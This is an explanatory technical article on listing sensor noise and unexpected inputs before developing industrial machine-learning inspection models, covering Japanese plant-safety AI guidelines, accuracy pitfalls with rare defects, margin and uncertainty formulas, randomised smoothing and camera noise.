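# Sensor noise and unexpected inputs in industrial machine-learning perception, and how to list them before development

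## Two classes of noise and the task of listing them in advance

Factories and process plants use machine-learning models for inspection work that people used to do by eye or with a gauge. A camera above a conveyor photographs metal castings, and a model sorts them into good and defective. Another model uses readings from vibration sensors on a mixing tank to detect bearing wear. These are perception models, which turn images or sensor readings into judgements such as "corroded" or "normal". To train one, engineers collect past images or readings, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

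The model works well as long as new inputs resemble its training examples. A shaking camera, a drifting temperature sensor, a new colour of paint or a snowfall can make them differ. Each possible cause of a disturbed or unexpected input is a noise candidate, which quality engineers also call a "noise factor" or "error factor". Some candidates are obvious to anyone who has walked round the plant, but others become apparent only when the model starts to fail, after the cameras are in place and the training data is fixed. This is the reason for trying to list the candidates before development starts.

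### From the pipe to the decision

The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, include a useful example of pipe inspection. Japan's industry ministry, health and labour ministry and Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) issued the guidelines together. Pipes in petroleum and chemical plants corrode on the outside, so maintenance engineers check them on regular rounds. This is heavy work, and high pipes need scaffolding. One plant owner therefore flies a drone past the pipes and has a model screen the pictures.

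Light from the pipe passes through the drone's lens onto an image sensor, where each picture element (pixel) gathers charge while the shutter is open. The camera amplifies the charge and digitises it by rounding it to a whole number, commonly one of 256 levels for each colour, so differences smaller than one level are lost. Software then preprocesses the picture, typically by compressing it, cropping it and shrinking it to the size that the model accepts, which can also erase a thin line of rust. The model computes a score from the remaining numbers, and a threshold turns the score into a decision on whether this stretch of pipe needs a visual inspection.

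If the model answers "yes", a maintenance engineer looks at the picture, checks the pipe on site if the picture warrants it, and decides whether to repair or replace it. If the model answers "no", nobody looks at the picture. The Liaison Council assumes in this case that no other mechanism corrects the model's output and that no independent safety system stops the pipe from leaking. A disturbance at the lens can therefore go uncorrected and prevent an inspection.

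Noise has different consequences in the council's case of an agitator, the device that stirs a reaction tank. A model compares the vibration of the bearings with that of the reduction gear. The two normally move in a fixed relation, which the plant owner found broke down about four months before a failure. The model measures how far current readings are from the normal relation and warns the maintenance planners. A separate, older system still guards against imminent failure, so a disturbed vibration reading can lead the owner to order spare parts at the wrong time but does not affect safety. The same amount of noise can be tolerable in one plant and dangerous in another, depending on what other safeguards are in place.

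### Measurement noise and out-of-environment inputs

Noise candidates fall into two classes. **Measurement noise** is the difference, caused by a sensor or an actuator, between the true state of the scene or process and the recorded data. An **out-of-environment input** is produced under conditions outside the operating environment, which is the written set of conditions (lighting, products, temperatures, process states) in which the team expects the model to work. Standards for vehicles and aircraft call this set the operational design domain.

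Motion blur is measurement noise in an image. If a drone lurches while photographing a sharp-edged patch of rust on a pipe, the image shows a brownish smear. *Assessing the Influence of Sensor-Induced Noise on Machine-Learning-Based Changeover Detection* (2024) tests a model that detects changeovers, the periods when a computer-controlled machine tool is being set up for its next job, on data with ten types of artificial sensor noise. These include Gaussian noise (random scatter around the true value), impulse noise (isolated spikes), Brown noise (a slow random wander) and periodic noise such as electrical hum. All ten types alter the recorded data without changing how the machine behaves.

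Actuators belong in the definition because plant data often contain commands as well as measurements. If the log records a command to open a valve to 50% but the worn valve stops at 46%, the data are wrong about the process even though every sensor is working correctly.

Snow on the pipe belongs to the other class. The camera may record the scene accurately, but the snow hides the pipe surface, and if the written description of the environment covers only bare pipes, the model should not be used to judge the image. The Liaison Council warns about snow and also about ordinary and anti-rust paint, which can hide the pipe's colour. Running-in is an example from sensor signals. After maintenance, operators run some equipment at low load to check it before full production, and the council advises teams to keep data from that period out of the training set. The vibration readings are accurate throughout,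 but a model trained only on normal production may misclassify the unfamiliar pattern as wear.

A team can usually tell the two classes apart by imagining a perfect sensor in place of the real one and asking whether the problem would go away. A perfect camera would remove blur but would still record snow. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To reduce measurement noise, a team can buy a better sensor, mount it more firmly or average several readings. None of these helps with snow, for which the team can collect snowy pictures, have the system refuse them or send a person.

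The test does not sort every case into a single class. Suppose the written environment allows flights only in daylight and someone flies at dusk. The low light is an out-of-environment condition, and the camera responds with a longer exposure, which adds blur. The list should include both disturbances, since a flight rule deals with the low light and a faster lens with the blur. The out-of-environment class also has no boundary until somebody writes down the operating environment, so before then nobody can call a snowy pipe unexpected.

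An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlike the training data, whether or not its conditions lie inside the operating environment. For example, if the owner listed galvanised pipes in the operating environment but nobody photographed any for the training data, the first picture of one is out-of-distribution even though the team promised that the system would handle such pipes.

Wrong training labels and deliberate attacks are not noise in this sense. If an engineer labels a rusty pipe as sound, the model learns from a wrong example, but the input picture is unchanged. An attack does change the input, but an adversary chooses the change to fool the model, whereas noise is unintentional.

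### Why a high correct-answer rate can hide useless inspection

Teams usually measure the harm a noise candidate does using the model's correct-answer rate, or accuracy, which is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly. Its errors are either misses, where it classifies a real defect or abnormality as normal, or false alarms, where it classifies a normal case as abnormal.

If 10 of 1,000 castings are defective, a model that passes every casting is right about 990 of them. Its correct-answer rate is 99%, but it misses every defect. A second model that finds 8 of the 10 defects and raises 30 false alarms among the 990 good castings is right 968 times, a rate of 96.8%. The second model has the lower correct-answer rate even though it finds most of the defects.

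The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the share of defective items, *m* the share of defective items that the model misses, and *f* the share of good items on which it raises a false alarm. Then

correct-answer rate = 1 − *p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

When *p* is 1%, catching no defects instead of all of them lowers the correct-answer rate by only one percentage point. Nearly all of the variation in the rate comes from *f*, so where defects are rare, as they are in any well-run factory, the rate mostly measures false alarms.

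Suppose blur on the casting line removes the fine texture that the second model relies on, so every casting looks smooth and the model passes them all. Misses rise from 2 to 10, but false alarms fall from 30 to zero, so the correct-answer rate rises from 96.8% to 99%. A team that tracked only this rate would record the blur as harmless, or even as an improvement. Each entry on a list of noise candidates therefore needs separate figures for its effect on misses and on false alarms.

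The Liaison Council treats misses and false alarms separately in the pipe case. It places misses under "risk avoidance" and asks developers to reduce them as much as possible, because a miss may end in a leak. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time, so it goes under "performance", where staying within a certain range is enough. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC tried the guideline out on pipe images. They had a model grade corrosion as A, B or C and set a limit on how often it graded a C as an A or B. Meeting this limit on false alarms would give no assurance about misses.

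### Where the demand for a list comes from

Japanese institutions began writing quality guidelines for machine learning around 2019 and 2020. The QA4AI consortium (Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based products and services) produced one for AI products in general. Matsu's *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (2022) lists its five axes as data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation, each with its own checklist. The consortium has kept revising the guideline, and *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a slide deck from the quality department of the software company SmartHR, links to an April 2025 edition.

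The other is the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. A committee of companies and universities drew it up, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, published it. The first edition came out in 2020 and the fourth in 2023, according to AIST's course announcement *AI品質マネジメント講座 第6期のご案内* (2025).

The three ministries found both documents too general for plants, because they also had to cover online shopping and automated driving. Plant owners had told them that a shutdown caused by a faulty model would mean huge losses, and one said it would trust AI only with non-critical equipment, which may not need much maintenance anyway. AI vendors complained that they could not get owners to understand how reliable their models were. So the ministries adopted the structure of AIST's first edition and added points specific to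 plants. They published the result in November 2020 and revised it in March 2021. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the revision clarified how the assessment of an AI system relates to established plant risk methods and added seven worked examples from real companies.

The explicit requirement to list noise candidates is item 113 of the checklist at the back. Its first question is "Do you identify noise candidates that affect AI?" The other questions are whether the team selects error factors and analyses their effects, and whether any candidate significantly degrades the model's performance. Item 113 appears only in the column for the ministries' own plant-specific points, not in the column for requirements from AIST. The ministries also marked it "common", so it applies to every project, however strict the project's other requirements are, including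 its level of stability testing.

The item offers little guidance. It gives no examples of candidates and no method for finding them, and its columns for the five typical plant uses, including pipe images, are blank. The ministries also placed it in the learning stage, when the team already has its data and is training the model.

The data design section of the same checklist covers much of what a team needs at the start. Under item 1, the team records the main causes of possible quality loss. The ministries suggest changes in the surroundings (season, weather, day and night, temperature, location), in the product, and in the state of the plant, such as start-up. Under item 22, the team identifies the most important environmental factors, which for pipe images are sunlight, weather, season and time of day. Item 18 covers the need for a mechanism to detect unsuitable data in operation, such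 as data from a different population than the training data. Plant engineers on site should check that the analysis covers all conditions of use.

The suggestions under item 1 (weather, product and plant state) mostly cover one class of noise, conditions of the scene or the process. A team that worked through them could list environments thoroughly and still omit a loose sensor mount or a dirty lens. Those would have to be listed under item 113, which has open wording. It makes sense to answer items 1 and 113 together at the start, and to return to 113 once there is a model on which to measure the effects.

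All of this is advisory in Japan. FDMA's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), the notice that sent the revised guideline to prefectures and fire departments on 30 March 2021, describes itself as advice under the Fire Defense Organization Act. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

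### What the list decides before development

A list first affects the choice of equipment. If the drone drifts at half a metre per second and the camera exposes for a hundredth of a second, the picture smears over 5 millimetres of pipe. If one pixel covers 1 millimetre, each point of rust spreads across five pixels. An exposure of a thousandth of a second cuts the smear to half a pixel but lets in a tenth of the light, so the owner needs a brighter lens, a more sensitive sensor or a lamp on the drone. This choice is easy before the purchase but costly afterwards, because a new camera produces pictures unlike those the model learned from, and the team may have to collect and label data again.

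Cheaper remedies also work best early. The Liaison Council suggests rules for taking the photographs so that data quality stays constant. It also mentions adding blurred pictures to the training set so that the model learns to cope with them, but cautions that this may make the system more complex and less certain. A team that lists blur in advance can weigh these options against the price of a camera. If it discovers the blur only in the finished data set, it has to either train on blurred pictures or fly again.

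Data collection depends on the list even more, because the team has to wait for some conditions to occur. A project that starts photographing in April will get no snow until winter. Start-ups and shutdowns of a large plant are rare, and the council notes that the interval between data collections can run to months or years. If snow is on the list in April, the team can plan to collect images in winter, or exclude snow from the operating environment and keep human inspectors for those weeks. Either choice is defensible, and better than putting the model into service in autumn without having decided how to handle snow.

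FDMA presents the guideline partly as a tool for agreements between plant owners and the companies that build their models. Owners can use it to set adequate requirements for vendors, and vendors can use it to explain the reliability of what they deliver. Two other documents deal specifically with such agreements. JDLA (2021), a handbook from the Japan Deep Learning Association, covers quality in contracts between AI start-ups and their client firms, on the ground that the AIST and QA4AI guidelines look at the quality of the finished product for its end users. It has a heading for robustness and separate entries for defect inspection and crack detection. In March 2026, AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, a Japanese initiative for AI quality management, published a framework for reaching such agreements. Its *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) explains the framework, which includes a requirements sheet.

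It is hard for a vendor to promise how well a model will perform before it exists, and the ministries do not ask for numerical targets at the outset. They expect the owner and vendor to set any targets they want after a trial and the first training runs, when they have some idea of what is possible. Conditions are easier to settle early. Before training, the two sides can agree that the model must cope with low sun and wet pipes, that snow is out of scope, and that the owner will supply pictures from both painted and unpainted lines. An owner who leaves wet pipes off the list will have a hard time arguing later that the vendor should have thought of them.

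## How a disturbed input lowers the correct-answer rate

Blur or sensor noise affects the correct-answer rate only when it changes the input enough to change the model's answer. The distance an input can move before this happens is called its margin. For the simplest kind of model, there are exact formulas for the margin and for the chance that random noise exceeds it.

### The margin of a single input

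A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose a corrosion model uses two numbers, the brownness *x*₁ and the roughness *x*₂ of a patch of pipe, and computes the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 20. A positive score means "corroded". A patch with brownness 6 and roughness 3 scores 10.

Inputs that score exactly zero form the boundary between the two answers. An input's distance from this boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the list of weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this formula for linear classifiers with two possible answers. The length here is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the patch has a margin *d* of 10/5 = 2. No disturbance shorter than 2 can change the answer.

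Now add Gaussian noise of size *s*, meaning that each input number gets its own random error with standard deviation *s*. The weights turn these errors into a random change in the score with standard deviation 5*s*. If *s* is 1, the answer changes only when the score falls by more than 10, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. In general,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(*d*/*s*),

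where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(*z*) is the probability that a Gaussian variable is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. At margin 2 the model is right 97.7% of the time when *s* is 1, 84.1% when *s* is 2 and 69.1% when *s* is 4. With ever more noise the figure approaches 50%, a coin toss. An input that the model gets wrong even without noise has a negative *d* in the formula, so noise sometimes corrects it.

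### Why a clean test score hides the fall

The inputs in a test set have different margins, so the correct-answer rate under noise is the average of Φ(*d*/*s*) over all the inputs. The table compares a model with margin 2 on every input with a model that has margin 4 on 80% of inputs and margin 1 on the other 20%.

| Noise size *s* | All inputs at margin 2 | 80% at margin 4, 20% at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
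| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 79.3% |

A test on clean data only counts how many inputs lie on the right side of the boundary, so both models score 100%. A test with mild noise can also mislead, because the uniform model scores slightly higher at *s* = 1 but nearly eight points lower at *s* = 2.

Real networks behave like this too. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to pictures of handwritten digits, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They used many training methods to train ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on clean and very lightly disturbed digits. At noise size 0.32, the best networks from ordinary training scored 97.4%, and the best from the spectral decoupling method scored 97.8%. At 0.48, the scores were 54.8% and 76.5%.

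Models trained by the same method can still differ in how well they handle disturbed inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed used in training. They all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a spread of about 0.1 points, but those scores left substantial ambiguity about how each would do on altered images.

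*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation, across many models, between scores on clean data and scores on shifted data, though some kinds of image corruption break the pattern. A team choosing between models can therefore treat a better clean score as weak evidence that a model will also do better on disturbed data, but still needs some disturbed data to find out how far the correct-answer rate falls.

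### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

A deep network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation, does not have a flat boundary, but the margin formula can still be a good approximation when errors are rare. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate. For each test image, they found the noise size at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. In a linear model, the boundary would be 2.33 times that size away. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image and, for most test images on several networks, found it at roughly the predicted distance.

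With stronger noise the approximation can fail badly. In the digit experiment, a rate of 97.4% at noise size 0.32 corresponds to a single margin of 0.62. With that margin, the formula predicts 94% at 0.40 and 90% at 0.48, but the ordinarily trained networks scored 84.0% and 54.8%. Part of the gap arises because each digit has nine possible wrong answers, but nine independent boundaries at equal distances would still give a rate near 74% at 0.48. Li and colleagues found that a network of this kind relied on small local details of the picture. Noise corrupts these details easily, and beyond some level they no longer help to identify the digit.

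A large margin does not guarantee a good score in noise. Ford and colleagues examined a digit-recognition model trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The training made it more resistant to those changes but did not improve its score in random noise. A team therefore needs to test at the strongest noise it expects in the plant, rather than extrapolate from mild noise or a measured margin.

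### Offsets and shared errors

The formula also assumes that errors in different inputs are independent, so they partly cancel when the model adds them up. Errors with a common cause, such as a dimming lamp, may not cancel in this way.

JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, illustrates this with ten resistors. A laboratory calibrates all ten against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Because they share one error, their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms, which is too small by a factor of √10. Likewise, if a model adds up *n* inputs with equal weights, a shared error of size *s* moves the score √*n* times as far as independent errors of that size typically do. For a patch of 10,000 pixels, the factor is 100.

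The general formula for the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i*, *s*ᵢ is the size of its error, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of inputs *i* and *j*. If two weights have opposite signs, a positive correlation makes the variance smaller. The agitator model, for example, compares the vibration of the bearings with that of the reduction gear, so an error that raises both readings together may largely cancel out. Whether correlation does harm depends on what the model does with the readings.

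A constant offset shifts every input for every item by the same amount. Suppose that 1% of castings are defective, that every casting has margin 2 and that *s* is 1. The model then misses 2.3% of the defects and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the good castings. If the lamp ages and shifts every casting one unit towards "good", defective castings have margin 1 and misses rise to 15.9%, while good castings have margin 3 and false alarms fall to 0.1%. The correct-answer rate *rises* from 97.7% to 99.7%. Averaging several photographs of each casting would reduce the random noise but not the offset.

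The direction of a disturbance matters a great deal in images because they consist of so many numbers. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at *s* = 0.1. The decision boundary is then 0.23 from the original image. In a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, noise of this size typically moves the input by 5.54, more than 20 times as far, but hardly any of the movement is towards the boundary. A systematic disturbance pointing straight at the boundary would change the answer once it reached a size of 0.23. Few physical causes will point exactly that way, but an offset that points partly towards the boundary pushes every picture in that direction.

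### When the output is a number

Some models estimate a quantity, such as the remaining wall thickness of a pipe. A team can still define a correct-answer rate for such a model by counting an estimate as correct if it is within a set tolerance of the true value. The team then needs to know how widely the estimates scatter.

The usual tool is the law of propagation of uncertainty. For each input, the team takes the derivative of the output, meaning how much the estimate changes per unit of that input, and multiplies it by the input's standard uncertainty (its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation). If the errors are independent, it squares these contributions, adds them and takes the square root:

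*u*(*y*) = √( Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² *u*(*x*ᵢ)² ).

Suppose the model estimates thickness from an ultrasonic pulse's travel time and the temperature. If the estimate changes by 3 mm per microsecond and the timer is uncertain by 0.02 microseconds, the timer contributes 0.06 mm. If the thermometer contributes 0.08 mm, the total is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10 mm. The team can calculate these contributions without knowing the model's internal formula. JCGM allows the team to raise and lower each input by its uncertainty and take half the difference between the two outputs, which works for any trained network the team can run.

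If the errors are Gaussian and there is no offset, the share of estimates within a tolerance *t* is 2Φ(*t*/*u*) − 1, where *u* is the standard error. With a tolerance of 0.2 mm, a standard error of 0.1 mm gives about 95% and one of 0.2 mm gives about 68%. If the timer and thermometer errors are correlated and always push the estimate the same way, their contributions add up to 0.14 mm, and the share drops from 95% to 85%.

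So far this covers only the sensors, but a trained model is an approximation and would make errors even with perfect readings. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, warn that leaving out model error understates the uncertainty. One established way to include it is to take the square root of the sum of the squared sensor and model errors. A model error of about 0.17 mm would raise the total from the sensors' 0.10 mm to about 0.20 mm, and lower the correct-answer rate from 95% to 68%. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, say the average error on a validation set is not enough because it does not give the uncertainty of an individual estimate. They calibrate the model against reference values, as one would calibrate an instrument.

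Derivatives describe a model only close to the current input. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If such a unit's input is exactly zero and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is added, the noise averages zero but the output averages about 0.4, because the unit blocks only the negative errors. The derivative method predicts no change in the average. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) derives the exact mean and variance for networks with one layer of these units and Gaussian input noise, but its approach gives only an approximation for deeper networks. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes an alternative, the Monte Carlo method, in which one runs the model on many randomly disturbed inputs and looks at the spread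 of the results.

### What training with added noise does

Engineers can also disturb the training data on purpose without changing the labels. For a linear model trained to minimise squared error, the error on a disturbed input, averaged over the noise, equals the error on the clean input plus *s*² times the sum of the squared weights. Training with noise therefore favours small weights, and a model that reaches the same scores with smaller weights has larger margins.

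Suppose ten pixels carry the same information. A model could put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.1 on each. The score is the same, but spreading the weight reduces the length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.32, so the margin more than triples. A model that does this is in effect averaging the pixels. Averaging doesn't protect against an offset, though, because the weights add up to 1 in both cases, and brightening all ten pixels by one unit still moves the score by one unit.

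Deep networks also need noisy training examples for another reason. Cohen and colleagues point out that moderately strong noise changes images so much that the sets of noisy and clean images hardly overlap, so a network trained only on clean images has not been trained on anything similar to the noisy ones.

Training with noise can raise the correct-answer rate on some disturbed images and lower it on others. When Ford and colleagues trained a photograph classifier with Gaussian noise, its correct-answer rate rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy images and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast. The ten-pixel example roughly predicts this, since fog and contrast change neighbouring pixels together, but there may be other causes in a deep network. The noise-trained network scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise, but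 only 10% when the noisy pictures had been saved as compressed JPEG files. A plant that compresses its images before analysis should therefore add noise before the compression step when it trains and tests.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing adds noise while the model is in use as well. The system makes many noisy copies of an input, has the model classify each one, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the model answers "corroded" on at least a share *p* of the copies, where *p* is more than half and the added noise has size σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer will then stay the same under any change to the input shorter than

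*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7%, *R* is 0.5.

The proof makes no assumption about the model. Among all classifiers that answer "corroded" on a share *p* of the copies, a shift of length δ lowers that share most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than *R*. A linear classifier only approximates a deep network, but here it gives the exact worst case.

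On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed a correct answer within radius 0.5 for 49% of the test images, and the smoothed model's ordinary correct-answer rate was 67%. At radius 3.0, which needed stronger noise, the guaranteed rate was 12% and the ordinary rate was 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds because the procedure classified 100,000 noisy copies to estimate *p*. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

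These radii are small for a factory camera. Such a photograph has about 150,000 colour values. Raising each of them by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.5. Random noise of a third of a level on every value has a length of about 0.5. Measuring the correct-answer rate directly makes more sense for random noise. The guarantee is more useful against small changes that might point in the worst possible direction. Its radius is the same in every direction, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have worked on extending the method to regions of other shapes.

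Such regions do not help with new conditions. Snow on a pipe changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the snowy picture lies far outside the radius around the picture of the bare pipe. The system can compute a new radius around the snowy picture, but this guarantees only that small changes will not alter the answer. If the pipe under the snow is rusty and the system answers "sound", it will give the same wrong answer for every picture within the new radius.

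### Why unexpected inputs follow another law

The effect of out-of-environment inputs depends mainly on how often they occur. If a share *q* of all inputs comes from outside the operating environment, then

overall rate = (1 − *q*) × rate inside + *q* × rate outside.

If a model is right on 98% of expected inputs and 60% of unexpected ones, and unexpected inputs make up *q* = 5% of the total, its overall correct-answer rate is 96.1%. The loss is small on average, but the unexpected inputs may all come at once. If the 5% is snow, the model could be right only 60% of the time for 18 days in a row in winter.

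Developers can measure a model's correct-answer rate under its training conditions with held-out data from those conditions. If the training and test pictures contain no snow, they can't be used to measure or bound the rate on snowy pictures. For any two-answer classifier trained on such pictures, one could build a second that gives the opposite answer only when there is snow. Both would score the same on all the training and test data, but if the first is right on 60% of snowy pictures, the second is right on 40%. Random noise tends to push a linear two-way classifier's correct-answer rate towards 50%, but an unexpected kind of input can make a model wrong every time.

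Ordinary models with similar scores on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data, according to earlier findings cited in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic changes of conditions. In the WILDS experiments, however, scores from repeated training runs varied only slightly more on unfamiliar data (a standard deviation of 2.6 points) than on familiar data (2.0 points). *WILDS* suggests that this may be because the models were trained on data from several sources and chosen using a validation set from outside the training conditions, which means that some unfamiliar data had already been collected.

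Without such data, a team can still bound the overall correct-answer rate. If the rate outside could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate in the example is between 93.1% and 98.1%. The width of that range is exactly *q*, which the team can estimate from weather records, production plans and maintenance schedules before training a model. The team can also reduce *q*, for instance by grounding the drone when there is snow.

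## Camera noise and its effect on image inspection

A camera turns light into numbers in several steps, and each step adds its own kind of error. The step where an error arises largely determines how it looks in the image and how to remove it.

### From the lamp to the image file

Lamps dim with age, which darkens the whole picture. Some also flicker with the mains supply, so a camera with a very short exposure takes lighter and darker pictures of the same part. The angle of the light changes how a scratch looks. If the surface reflects the lamp straight into the camera (bright field), a scratch looks like a dark line on bright metal. If the lamp shines from the side (dark field), smooth metal looks dark and the scratch looks bright. A long scratch can run from a bright-field area into a dark-field area. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025), a study of surface inspection, shows a model missing such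 scratches at the point where their appearance changes.

The lens spreads each point of the scene over a small disc. When the part is out of focus, the disc grows and fine scratches soften or disappear. Lenses also pass less light towards the edge, so the corners of the picture come out darker. Dust on the glass leaves a soft smudge in the same place in every picture.

A long exposure causes motion blur and can saturate bright pixels. A saturated pixel gives the maximum value no matter how much more light arrives, so a scratch inside a pure white patch is not visible in the image.

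Each camera pixel turns some of the photons (particles of light) that reach it into electrons. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between pictures even under a steady lamp, and the picture looks grainy. Heat frees more electrons, called dark current. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity and dark level, which leaves a faint fixed texture, and defective pixels appear as permanent bright or dark dots.

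The amplifier adds electronic noise, a grain that shows most in dark areas. Small differences between the circuits that read out the rows and columns leave stripes in the image. According to EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 for testing cameras, such stripes disturb many image-processing operations. A dark column also looks much like a straight scratch.

If a dim picture uses only 10 of the digitiser's 256 levels, smooth shading turns into visible steps, and a 5% change in brightness is smaller than one level.

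JPEG compression then discards fine detail within each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so faint scratches break up and the block edges may become visible. Shrinking the picture to the model's input size discards more detail. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured the effect of this shrinking on anomaly detectors, which learn from normal pictures and score how far a new picture differs from them. With the threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts, a detector called PatchCore passed 33% of good parts on pictures 128 pixels wide and 60% on pictures 512 pixels wide. But more pixels do not always help, since another detector, RD4AD, passed 45% of good parts at 256 pixels and 41% at 512.

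### The camera noise equation

EMVA models a pixel as a counter of electrons with three sources of random noise. For a camera whose output rises in proportion to the light,

σ_y² = K² (σ_d² + σ_e²) + σ_q².

Here σ_y is the standard deviation of one pixel's grey value over repeated pictures of the same scene, and K is the gain, in grey levels per electron. The other terms are:

- σ_e is the shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons. Its variance equals the average number of electrons, μ_e, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average varies by √10,000 = 100.
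- σ_d is the dark noise, which is present even without light. It comes from the readout circuits, the amplifier and the dark current.
- σ_q is the rounding error of the digitiser. Its variance is 1/12 of a squared grey level, which makes σ_q about 0.29 levels.

The dark current's share of σ_d grows with exposure time. At 100 electrons per second, a one-millisecond exposure adds an average of a tenth of an electron, which is negligible. A one-second exposure adds an average of 100 electrons, with a standard deviation of 10. Dark current also rises strongly with temperature, so a camera next to a furnace may have more noise than its data sheet lists.

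Dividing the signal by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio. In electrons,

SNR = μ_e / √(μ_e + σ_d² + σ_q²/K²).

The gain K appears only in the rounding term. Raising it brightens a dim picture but multiplies the signal and most of the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves much only when the sensor collects more electrons. Doubling the ratio takes twice as much light in dim conditions, where dark noise dominates, and four times as much in bright conditions.

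Suppose a camera has a read noise (the dark noise in a short exposure) of 10 electrons, and a scratch darkens a pixel by 5%. Ignoring rounding error, the scratch stands out from the noise by the following amounts, in noise widths (standard deviations of the noise).

| Electrons in a clean pixel | Electrons lost to the scratch | Total noise | Scratch in noise widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 100.5 | 5.0 |
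| 2,000 | 100 | 45.8 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.9 |

When a camera takes million-pixel pictures of clean metal at 10,000 electrons per pixel, noise alone makes a pixel as dark as the scratch about once every three pictures. At 400 electrons per pixel, noise makes nearly 190,000 pixels that dark in every picture.

A model can still find the scratch at 400 electrons if it combines many pixels. Averaging along a scratch 100 pixels long cuts the random noise to a tenth, so the scratch stands out by almost 9 times the remaining noise. A fixed stripe is an offset, so averaging does not remove it. Random noise therefore interferes most with detecting small pits, while column patterns interfere most with detecting long straight scratches.

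### How motion blur and noise compete for light

A conveyor belt moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.5 millimetres during a one-millisecond exposure. If each pixel covers 0.1 millimetres of the belt, every point blurs across 5 pixels.

How much motion blur hides a scratch depends on the scratch's direction. A scratch that runs along the belt only gets slightly longer. If a scratch one pixel wide runs across the belt, the blur spreads its 5% darkening over five pixels at 1% each. At 10,000 electrons per pixel, the darkening in each pixel falls from 500 electrons to 100, or from five standard deviations of the noise to one.

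An exposure of 0.2 milliseconds cuts the smear to one pixel but collects only 2,000 electrons, so the scratch stands out by 2.2 noise widths. To get back to five noise widths, the plant needs five times as much light during that exposure, for example from a flash that fires as each part passes.

### What image noise does to inspection models

AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) includes an early stability test of an inspection model, in a worked example rather than a real factory system. The example uses 7,348 photographs of pump impellers and a small network that sorts them into good and defective. The network classified 97.9% of the test pictures correctly. To measure stability, the developers calculated the pictures' margins, which averaged 1.91, with a minimum of 0.009. They then deleted borderline pictures from the training set and retrained the network,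 which raised the average margin to 1.97 and the minimum to 0.024.

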